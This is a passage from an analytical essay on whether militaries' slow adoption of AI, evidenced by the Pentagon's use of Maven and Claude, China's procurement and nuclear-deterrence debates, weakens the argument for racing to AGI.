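The best-known measure of Claude's effect is a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, which Steckler reports, citing an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). CSIS traces the increase to an anonymous NGA official in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, and GZERO Media (2026) also cites Manson for the figures. These reports appear to repeat one person's claim. NGA has run the imagery side of Maven since January 2023, according to its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*,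 so the official was describing the agency's own product.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, but averaged only around 340 a day over the first 38 days, for a total of 13,000. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, it could have handled that total in less than three days. By this rough check, finding targets was not what held the campaign back. The limit may have been aircraft, bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, which suggests that bombs were at least part of the limit.

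It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the first-day total. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. War on the Rocks says the pace was more than double that of the opening of the Iraq invasion in 2003. If forces in 2003 struck close to half as many targets without Maven, the tenfold gain can only be in processing targets, not in striking them. Manson herself told Tech Policy Press that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Before a planned attack, staff have time to prepare a list of targets with or without AI.

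She also reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had said only that it was using a variety of AI tools. She learned from her own reporting that Maven was the main one. Outsiders typically learn about military AI this way. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon and all 11 combatant commands about the system, most said little or nothing, and the Pentagon cited operational security. The Pentagon does release some material, but it is flattering. In March Stanley demonstrated Maven in a public video that a former senior defence official called an "extended Palantir commercial". The same official complained that people who watched it wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

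Secrecy can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is. Classified uses may have begun earlier than any public date, which would make the true lag shorter. Secrecy also hides failures, so systems appear to become useful sooner than they do. The Pentagon may not know the true lag either. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to War on the Rocks.

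### Losing access to Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a force can also lose a model it has already integrated. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused the language because its July 2025 contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. That refusal led to the Pentagon's February action against the company, and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude.

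Some units acted quickly. On 20 March a Marine colonel told the defence publication Janes that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Finding a substitute took longer. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one company and could not easily turn on other models, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This came about nine weeks after the break, faster than the usual 12 to 18 months. But authorisation is an early stage, and CSIS could not say which of the new models, if any, would be used in Maven.

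In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". Claude was still missing from GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok joined a few days later. A country can have the best model in the world while its armed forces go without it for months over a contract clause. This case is a counterexample to the race argument's usual assumption that a national lead in AI is also a military lead.

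### New commands and new ways of fighting

The last stage has barely begun. Its newest sign is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on 2 October 2026. Two months later, officials were still setting near-term deadlines for defining it, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, a new command changes force structure, so it will be worth watching how long this one takes to get units, money and a way of fighting.

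Stanley said that with Maven, commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them within minutes, with targets already marked, and that the military therefore has to rethink how it makes decisions. He also said that the organisations that have done best with AI changed how they operate instead of automating what they already did, which is what one would expect from the history of electricity. So nine years after Maven began, much of the rethinking is still to come.

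### China's armed forces

The Chinese record is much thinner and consists mainly of purchases. China's army publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, which show what it wants to buy and from whom, but seldom how units later used what it bought. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The established state arms companies led, but newer private firms and universities also won a significant share. So the Chinese army, like the American one, is drawing on civilian AI, and began doing so before DeepSeek made Chinese models famous.

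DeepSeek is the closest thing to a dated case. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to a Reuters report that October, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle in February that ran on DeepSeek's technology, less than six weeks after R1's release. That gap is not comparable to Grok's 231 days, because an unveiling is a kind of announcement. The comparable American date is Hegseth's appearance at SpaceX in January, not the day in August when people could log in. Norinco may also have used an earlier DeepSeek model, and it had a commercial reason to mention the most talked-about AI in the country.

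Open models give China one likely advantage. An army can download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own computers, so the company cannot withdraw them over terms of use as Anthropic could withhold Claude. The army still has to certify the models, connect them to its data and train people to use them. Steckler notes reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. That is a change in training, the last of the five stages, but it prepares soldiers more to fight against AI than to use it.

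None of this measures China's lag in days or months, and the case against racing depends on the lag in both countries. Evidence that the Pentagon is slow suggests that an American lead in AI would take time to become military power. It doesn't show that the same is true of a Chinese lead, which is what Americans who favour racing mostly fear.

### Compared with weapons

Conventional weapons take far longer to deliver than any of the chatbots did. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of June 2025 that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average from their start to deliver even an initial capability. That is about 19 times as long as Grok took to reach the portal.

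The two periods start at different points, however. The 12 years include designing and building the weapon, whereas xAI had already built Grok when Hegseth announced it. The auditors measure weapons from the start of the programme. By that measure, Maven took about nine years to reach the scale of the Iran campaign, though it had been useful for some time before that. The Pentagon can now put a commercial model into one of its existing systems in months.

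Anthropic's claim that governments can field new capabilities in "weeks, not years" looks too strong for most of the cases with known dates. It might hold for a new version of a model already inside Maven, but outsiders can't check that case. It doesn't hold for a first model from a new supplier, where fielding took about seven months even for unclassified office work.

The relevant figure for Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, which is about weapons and trained crews, is closer to 12 years. The Pentagon is trying to field cheap hardware faster. Michael said in May that it had set aside $1.1 billion to buy 200,000 small lethal drones by 2027 and had opened the competition to many more companies. If those drones arrive on time and units know how to use them, the 12-year average will be a poor guide to how long it takes to field the weapons that matter most for AI.

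## From slow integration to less reason to race

Slow adoption does not settle by itself whether a state should race. The reply to the race argument also needs a premise about how long leads in AI last, and then two further steps:

1. Armed forces take years or decades to turn a new AI capability into usable power.
2. Leads in AI are short, or erode before the leader can make much use of them.
3. So the first state to have AGI gains little usable military advantage.
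4. So a state's security gives it less reason to race.

The reply needs both premises, that leads are short and that militaries adopt technology slowly. A state with a 30-year lead could spend 20 years rearming and still fight with weapons its rival had not yet invented. A state with a six-month lead could do a lot of damage if its forces could use every new model on the day it came out. The military value of a lead depends on its length relative to the time a technology takes to spread through a force, and people who make the reply seldom compare the two.

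The conclusion applies only to military reasons for racing. A state may still want AGI first for other reasons, such as profit or medical research. Some military reason to race also remains, since a small military edge is still worth having. And the conclusion holds only if the premises are true of the rival too.

The reply can hold even if AGI is close, but it is weaker if AGI arrives suddenly, because a sudden jump in capability could turn a lead of a few months into a very large advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the ideas that AGI is close and that it will arrive suddenly became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT.

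### Who holds the whole argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, come closest to stating the full argument. They argue that the first country to build AGI would not dominate the world, because AI capabilities and the knowledge needed to build models spread quickly between countries. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can keep secrets on that scale. They expect no country to hold a lasting lead in invention.

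They also deny that a lead of a few months would be critical while it lasted. They argue that competition between great powers depends on which country better spreads AI through its economy, which takes decades. They apply this to American controls on chip exports, which even supporters expect to widen the gap with China by no more than a few months. They write that such a gain matters little if it is "a matter of months in a game of decades". They call a Manhattan Project for AGI misguided for similar reasons.

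However, they again exclude military AI in a footnote to the passage about dominance. This is a serious gap, because force is the main means by which the winner of a race is supposed to dominate others. The premise about armed forces has to come from another source, such as Horowitz's theory or Steckler's interviews.

The same exclusion limits what they say about arms races in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define an arms race there as competitors deploying more and more powerful AI with too little oversight, for fear of losing to someone less careful. In their view, this is an old problem that regulators have solved in one industry after another, including meatpacking, steamboats and aviation. They see no straightforward reason to expect such a race between countries, because accidents caused by lax rules mostly hurt the country with those rules. They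 compare this to nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but had no comparable race to build power stations.

That reasoning makes sense for self-driving cars but not for armed forces, because other people bear most of the losses when military AI goes wrong, as Sullivan argues. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nuclear weapons may be the right comparison for military AI, but they don't develop the point further.

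Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the argument to military power and conclude that states should not race. But slow adoption is only one of their reasons, alongside the risk of catastrophe and the chance to influence whether a rival races, so much of their case would still hold if armed forces adopted AI quickly.

One can also reach the full conclusion by studying war instead of technology. Most wars are limited, meaning that states use only a fraction of their resources to pursue particular political aims. The United States was far ahead of the Taliban in every kind of military technology but left Afghanistan in 2021 without having won, because it was not willing to commit the resources needed to win. On this view, a lead in superintelligence would not decide most conflicts either, at least for a while. A state could therefore give up some speed for safety, though it would still want to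 keep its economy competitive.

This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on slow integration, but Afghanistan is a favourable example for it. The technological lead mattered a great deal in the Gulf War of 1991, which was also a limited war. Technology seems to help much more in destroying an army than in governing a country afterwards. Those who favour racing mainly fear that technology would be used to destroy an army in a direct contest between the United States and China.

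### Who supplies only a premise

Several sceptics of the race metaphor make part of the reply without endorsing the rest. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, points out that each side in past arms races could measure the other's strength simply by counting its battleships or missiles. Like Scharre, he denies that AI is a weapon, and he complains that discussions jump from the technology to national power and skip the many steps in between. He also thinks neither side can keep AI from the other, because a country with weaker chips can combine more of them or find workarounds in software.

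This supports both premises, but Lewis still wants the United States to speed up research and stay connected to innovation abroad. He objects to trying to win by hindering the opponent, which he thinks can damage America's own ability to invest and innovate.

According to an article in Lawfare, weapons research can bring a temporary advantage on the battlefield, but even before the digital era new weapons spread rapidly to other countries with the means to build them. This is good evidence against permanent dominance but weaker evidence against racing, since a temporary advantage can still win a war if the war comes at the right time.

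In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin likewise questions whether the first country to AGI would win a permanent advantage, while accepting that the competition with China is real. But Aschenbrenner's Gulf War argument requires only a lead that lasts long enough to use, not a permanent one.

In *Winning Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what a country would do if it reached AGI a year before China, or two at most. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have a strong reason to hurry. If the winner does nothing while they catch up, it gains little. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead for safety work and to bargain with China from strength. But the bargaining works only if China believes that the lead will become military power before it disappears, so his answer also depends on fast integration.

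### Whether states must plan for the fast case

Defenders of racing can grant that integration will probably be slow and still object that states have to plan for the case where it isn't. Much depends on what "at least for a while" means. If one side's AI gave it the equivalent of centuries of extra research, it might shut down its rival's AI research, weapons and power grid almost at once, much as in Aschenbrenner's fast scenario. That side would risk little money and few lives, so the lack of political will that limits most wars would no longer restrain it. As long as this is a real possibility, it is hard to see how a state could prepare for it without also trying to be first.

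The objection succeeds only if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the armed forces can use it almost at once, and large attacks cost little more than small ones. The last condition looks doubtful for at least the first couple of years. Crippling a country the size of China would probably still require enormous numbers of drones or some very expensive new weapon, and the attacker would have to protect its own data centres in the meantime. A superintelligence might find a cheaper way, such as machines that copy themselves, but nobody knows how likely that is.

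The objection is good because it holds even if the fast case is unlikely. Suppose the evidence on slow integration persuades a government to lower its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 50 percent to 10 percent. Most defence ministries would still spend heavily to avoid a 10 percent chance of being at a rival's mercy.

Racing is poor insurance against the fast case, though, if it makes that case worse. In the fast case, a laboratory has the least time to check whether its systems are safe. A rival also has the most reason to attack early, since a government that expects to be disarmed within months has little to gain by waiting. The fast case therefore raises the risks of racing along with the benefits. A state can also prepare in ways that don't require it to be first, for example by protecting its power grid and nuclear forces against cyberattack.

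### How long the leads are

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about two months to more than a year, depending on the tests and the period. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models that were two months old.

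The difference comes largely from which tests each side used. On one set of school mathematics olympiad problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a non-public test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Companies can tune their models to public tests, so the non-public ones are probably a better guide. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests in advance and did not choose them by their results.

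The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026) reports a much closer contest, citing a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford's AI Index. A gap in scores can't be read as a length of time, because a few percentage points may take weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how fast the leaders are improving.

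For countries without a strong AI industry, the more useful figure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models. Epoch AI measured this lag daily from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up slightly from three months in the period to October 2025.

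That method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months. A cruder calculation gives about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on the index and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. All of these figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

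A reasonable range for the present lead is therefore four to eight months. The estimates date from spring 2026 or earlier and describe today's models. Nobody can measure a lead in AGI. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison assumes a lead of one to three years, which is longer than most of these figures, although the intelligence explosion he expects could lengthen the present lead.

### A simple model of lead and spread

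Whether a lead of several months matters depends on the kind of delay armed forces face in adopting AI. If both sides face the same fixed wait, the contest moves to a later date but the lead stays the same, even when the wait is much longer than the lead. Suppose two rivals must each wait exactly five years after reaching AGI before they can field anything. If one reaches AGI in January 2030 and the other in July 2030, they start fielding in January 2035 and July 2035, so the leader is still six months ahead.

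A slow spread through the force is different, because then neither side changes much in six months. A simple model illustrates this. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the last users join. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

share of the force using the technology = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt))

Here t is the number of years since half the force had the technology (negative before that), and k sets how steep the curve is. Let T be the number of years it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the force. It follows from the formula that k is about 4.4 divided by T. Now let a rival follow the same curve L years later. The gap between the two is widest when the leader is as far past the halfway point as the follower is short of it. At that moment:

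largest gap = tanh(1.1 × L/T)

The function tanh is close to the number inside the brackets when that number is small, and levels off at 1, or 100 percent, when it is large. We can check the formula with a lead as long as the spread. The leader then reaches 90 percent just as the follower reaches 10 percent, so the gap should be 80 percentage points, and tanh(1.1) is 0.80.

A six-month lead produces a gap of at most about 5 percentage points if the technology takes ten years to spread, and 50 points if it takes one year. The table shows the largest gap for other leads.

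| Lead | Spread takes 1 year | Spread takes 5 years | Spread takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (DeepSeek's own results) | 18 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 4 months (open models, early 2026) | 35 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 8 months (US government estimate for China) | 62 points | 15 points | 7 points |
| 14 months (widest Chinese lag since 2023) | 86 points | 25 points | 13 points |
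| 24 months (top of Anthropic's range for 2028) | 98 points | 41 points | 22 points |

The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows where the reply is strong. If AI spreads through an armed force over ten years, the measured leads produce gaps of at most 13 points, and the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for produces a gap of only 22. If AI spreads in one year, an eight-month lead leaves the leader with most of its force equipped and the follower with very little.

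Both speeds are realistic for different uses. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal reached most of the workforce within ten months of opening, so T may be about a year for access to a chatbot. For new kinds of units with new equipment and doctrine, T is probably closer to ten years and may be longer. The reply therefore works best for the changes that would most alter the balance of power, at least if Horowitz is right that the hard organisational changes are the ones that matter.

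In the model, slow spread makes the leader's advantage smaller but also makes it last longer, which people who make the reply tend to miss. The gap added up over the whole period always equals the lead, however slow the spread. With a six-month lead, the gap stays above half its peak for about 11 months under a one-year spread and about eight years under a ten-year spread. A state that is 5 points ahead for eight years probably can't impose its will on a rival of similar size, so this still counts against a decisive advantage. But the gap could matter in a close contest, and the leader would have years to choose when to act.

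### What the model leaves out

Rivals take different amounts of time to start fielding a model. A state's practical lead is therefore its laboratory lead plus any extra time its rival needs, or minus any time by which the rival is faster. Grok reached the Pentagon's portal 231 days after its announcement. If a Chinese force could put a downloaded model to the same use within a week or two, it would cancel almost all of an eight-month American lead for that kind of work. If the Chinese army's procedures are slower than the Pentagon's, the American lead is longer in practice than in the laboratory. There is too little public evidence to tell which is true.

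The speed of spread can differ too, and this may matter more. Suppose the leader's force needs ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, while a follower reaches 10 percent eight months later but needs only five years. In the model, the follower overtakes 16 months after the leader passed 10 percent, so a country that adopts technology twice as fast can start second and still get ahead.

Rivals can also copy the leader. The leader has to find out by trial and error which uses of AI work and how to organise units around them, but a rival can avoid many of the leader's mistakes by watching its exercises and wars. If a rival steals the finished model, the leader's lead in the laboratory almost disappears. Both effects weaken the case for racing. But practice may teach things that nobody can learn by watching, as the Soviet Union discovered when it tried to build a carrier fleet.

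The reply's most serious problem is that the model treats AI as a fixed product, like a particular rifle. Both sides would keep improving their AI while their armed forces were still waiting for it. If AI research speeds itself up, a lead that was six months when the race ended could equal ten years of ordinary progress by the time anyone fielded the results. If the spread took ten years, the largest gap would then be 80 points rather than 5. Better AI might also speed up the spread.

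Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither. They think AI research will run into limits such as the cost of computing and the need to collect real-world data. But they say in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about research, and that unbounded improvement could have sudden effects even if AI still spread slowly. Fast improvement might sometimes help the follower instead of the leader, because a force that spends years installing an early system can get stuck with it while a late starter goes straight to a better one.

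Finally, the model counts every part of a force equally, although some parts matter far more than others. A country's first nuclear bomb was a tiny share of its arsenal, but its rivals still had to treat it differently. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the question of whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance. If it did, we would learn very little from the share of ordinary units using it.

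Cyberattack is the nearest present example, because a small team can carry one out without waiting for the rest of the force. The American lead also looks large there. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models became able to run code of their choice on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The results are preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders, but a lead of this kind could be useful long before AI had spread to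 even 5 percent of an armed force.

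## A delayed advantage compared with a limited one

The military advantage from reaching AGI first could come late, or it could be small even when it comes. Opponents of racing often make both claims together, but the claims have different implications. If the advantage is late but decisive, a state that fears defeat in 2045 still has reason to want AGI before its rival. If the advantage is limited, states have less reason to race, even if their armed forces could use every new model on the day it came out.

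Slow adoption supports the claim that AI's military advantage will be delayed much better than the claim that it will be limited, because it puts no cap on what the technology can finally do. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* (a second strike is a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack) argues that nuclear weapons probably only buy time, and that even nuclear states will eventually lose out if they have no comparable AI.

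### Nuclear weapons as a limit

The political scientist James Fearon argues that the advantage from AGI would be limited in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection on the AGI race. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, and his argument doesn't depend much on when either arrives. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can skip that step. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without a strong ally, it would once have been helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

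Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. So even if AGI made one country many times richer than a nuclear-armed rival, that country could not safely use its wealth to conquer the rival.

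To escape this limit, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The first option, a disarming strike, means hitting submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. The operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could test it in advance. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it is still only 74 percent. Real failures would not be independent, since one flaw in the plan could spare a whole class of weapons. This makes complete success more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also makes it more likely that many weapons survive.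 Without a test, the attacker also can't know whether its chance of destroying each weapon is 99 percent or 90 percent.

Fearon explains that the defender can make the problem harder. It can build decoys and choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict without information it can't get. It can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and back up its communications with printed code tables. If missile defences became very good, it could hide small bombs in the attacker's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

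The argument that AI's military advantage is limited depends partly on delay, because decoys and new delivery systems work only if the defender has time to build them, unlike a coin flip, which works however clever the attacker is. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani are fairly optimistic, because many countermeasures are low-tech. A country can hang netting over its roads or drive its missile trucks faster without having good AI. But it may not realise that it needs to if the leading state only gets better at analysing data that it already collects.

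Fearon's limit applies to the conquest of nuclear-armed states, but states also use armies for other purposes. He expects AGI to help against countries without nuclear weapons, and in fights over territory that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also says better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Someone who favours racing for Taiwan's sake can therefore accept nearly everything he says about nuclear weapons. Fearon himself concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first gives less reason for "costly or extreme policy measures".

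### Limits in conventional war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI would give a real advantage in wars fought without nuclear weapons, but one that is easy to overstate. Weisiger considers separately what an army would gain from better decisions and from faster ones.

Better decisions give a limited advantage in war because enemies avoid being predictable. A child who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will do as well against a genius as against another child. Intelligence helps more in war than in that game, but some of the same logic applies. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI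 might have found the best plan available, but even that plan would have been a gamble. Attackers also take heavy losses when they try to break defenders who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly. An AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks those losses would still be substantial.

Faster decisions, for example by swarms of drones, might overwhelm such defences at first. Weisiger expects the enemy to adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine, where they use jammers and simple netting against drones. Whatever gives one side an edge becomes an obvious target for the other, so the leader has to keep replacing what it loses, and can do so only as fast as its factories allow. He also thinks that AI well short of AGI would already provide many of the benefits of speed, so AGI itself would add less.

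Finally, military victory doesn't guarantee political success, as the United States found in Afghanistan. AGI might make occupation harder, because people who suspect that the occupier's messages are AGI propaganda may resist more. Weisiger concludes that the gains from moving first would be comparatively limited. If policymakers agree, he writes, "incentives for secrecy and highly accelerated pursuit of AGI will be relatively limited".

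His point about politics holds at any speed, but his points about adaptation and factories may not. In Ukraine, both sides can invent and build at roughly similar speeds. If one side could do so ten times faster than the other, the slower side's nets and jammers might always come too late.

### How AI might break deterrence

Other analysts think that AI could remove the nuclear limit. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that superintelligence could create windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. It contrasts this warning with the view of Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine".

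Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the technical case in more detail. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to do six things:

1. Prevent the defender from launching as soon as it detects an attack.
2. Find and destroy its missile submarines.
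3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its missile silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has kept all this out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million for each missile, the defender can outbuild the attacker. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, because so much of that cost is intellectual work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent.

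With hardware that cheap, the leader could watch the oceans and roads with many radar satellites, follow submarines with underwater drones and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Pimpale thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He doubts that hackers could disable a warning system, but thinks they could confuse or delay it.

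Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his conclusion. A tenfold fall brings the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold fall. If AI eliminated all the research, administration and sales costs at the two rocket companies, 31 to 51 percent of their spending would remain, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two to three, not ten. He argues that the fall could be larger because components would get cheaper too and defence products carry more paperwork to automate. But he has to assume big savings on manufacturing as well as design. Winter-Levy adds that the defender can answer interceptors with decoys, which are often much cheaper to build.

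Even if the costs fell that far, satellites and interceptors on this scale would take years to build, and rivals could watch the buildup. Pimpale therefore describes an advantage that would arrive late but be decisive. He advises a threatened state to expand its arsenal, negotiate, or disrupt the leader's AI development before the gap becomes too large.

Even an imperfect disarming strike could matter, however. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed a different view, called damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and a country that expects to lose only two can make more credible threats. If that is right, AI could improve a state's position in Fearon's auction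 without making it safe from retaliation.

A state may also act before it is certain that its deterrent will fail. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning if they believe their deterrent might fail, even before anyone has finished the satellites. Fearon accepts that restoring a weakened deterrent could be costly and dangerous, and Weisiger thinks military AI would be destabilising if leaders believed the stronger claims about it. So a government could race, or even consider a preventive attack, over an advantage that would have turned out to be limited.

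### Missile submarines

Missile submarines are a good test of how soon an advantage from AI would arrive and how large it would be, because they are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide under water. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed.

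American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Suppose a search covers 30 million square kilometres, divided into 300,000 squares ten kilometres on a side. If the detector wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 empty squares, each sweep produces about 300 false alarms, compared with perhaps ten real submarines. AI can lower that error rate, but Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that detectors face an unavoidable trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Stefanick also argues that new sensors are easier to install and use near home than in distant oceans, so they will probably help countries protect their own submarines before they help anyone hunt them.

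*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found only one real improvement, an incremental one from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. This contradicts Pimpale, who relies heavily on satellites. Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples is more impressed by the new technology, and that Chinese authors have claimed a sensor network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two British analysts caution that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature. In *China’s Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent, but that China could build up a serious threat close to its own coast.

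| Forecast | How soon | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Stupples, in Asia Times | Mid-2030s | Oceans become transparent, as the sky did with radar |
| Pimpale | Mid-2030s, with a large AI lead | Submarines exposed at scale |
| Horowitz | Over 10 to 15 years | A growing threat near China, but no transparent ocean |
| Stefanick | Not in the next 20 years | Missile submarines can still retaliate |
| Sanchez | Highly unlikely in the coming decades | Small gains in passive sonar |

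AI could make the dates in this table wrong by speeding up research. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells frontier models. But it shows how easily the dates could change, since 20 years of ordinary progress would take two.

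Faster research would change the forecasts of when submarines become vulnerable more than it would change Stefanick's reasons for thinking that the vulnerability would be partial. The ocean would still be noisy, and the defender could still use jamming and decoys. The leader would also have to build the sensors and place some of them in waters where its rivals could sabotage them. The forecasts are therefore less reliable than Stefanick's reasons.

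The Cold War offers a precedent for a partial advantage. Winter-Levy says that for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Today Russia and China keep their missile submarines in waters near home, where Stefanick expects aircraft, mines and shore-based defences to threaten anything hunting them. American missile submarines lack that protection but have far more ocean to hide in.

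Better detection could do more harm to attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and often must operate close to an enemy's coast. Horowitz warns that China's sensor network and underwater drones could undermine American submarines in the waters around Taiwan, where their stealth helps deter an invasion. The network is still being researched and prototyped. If it works, China could gain an advantage that takes ten or 15 years to arrive and leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but still matters a great deal to Taiwan.

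## Uses of AI that need little military integration

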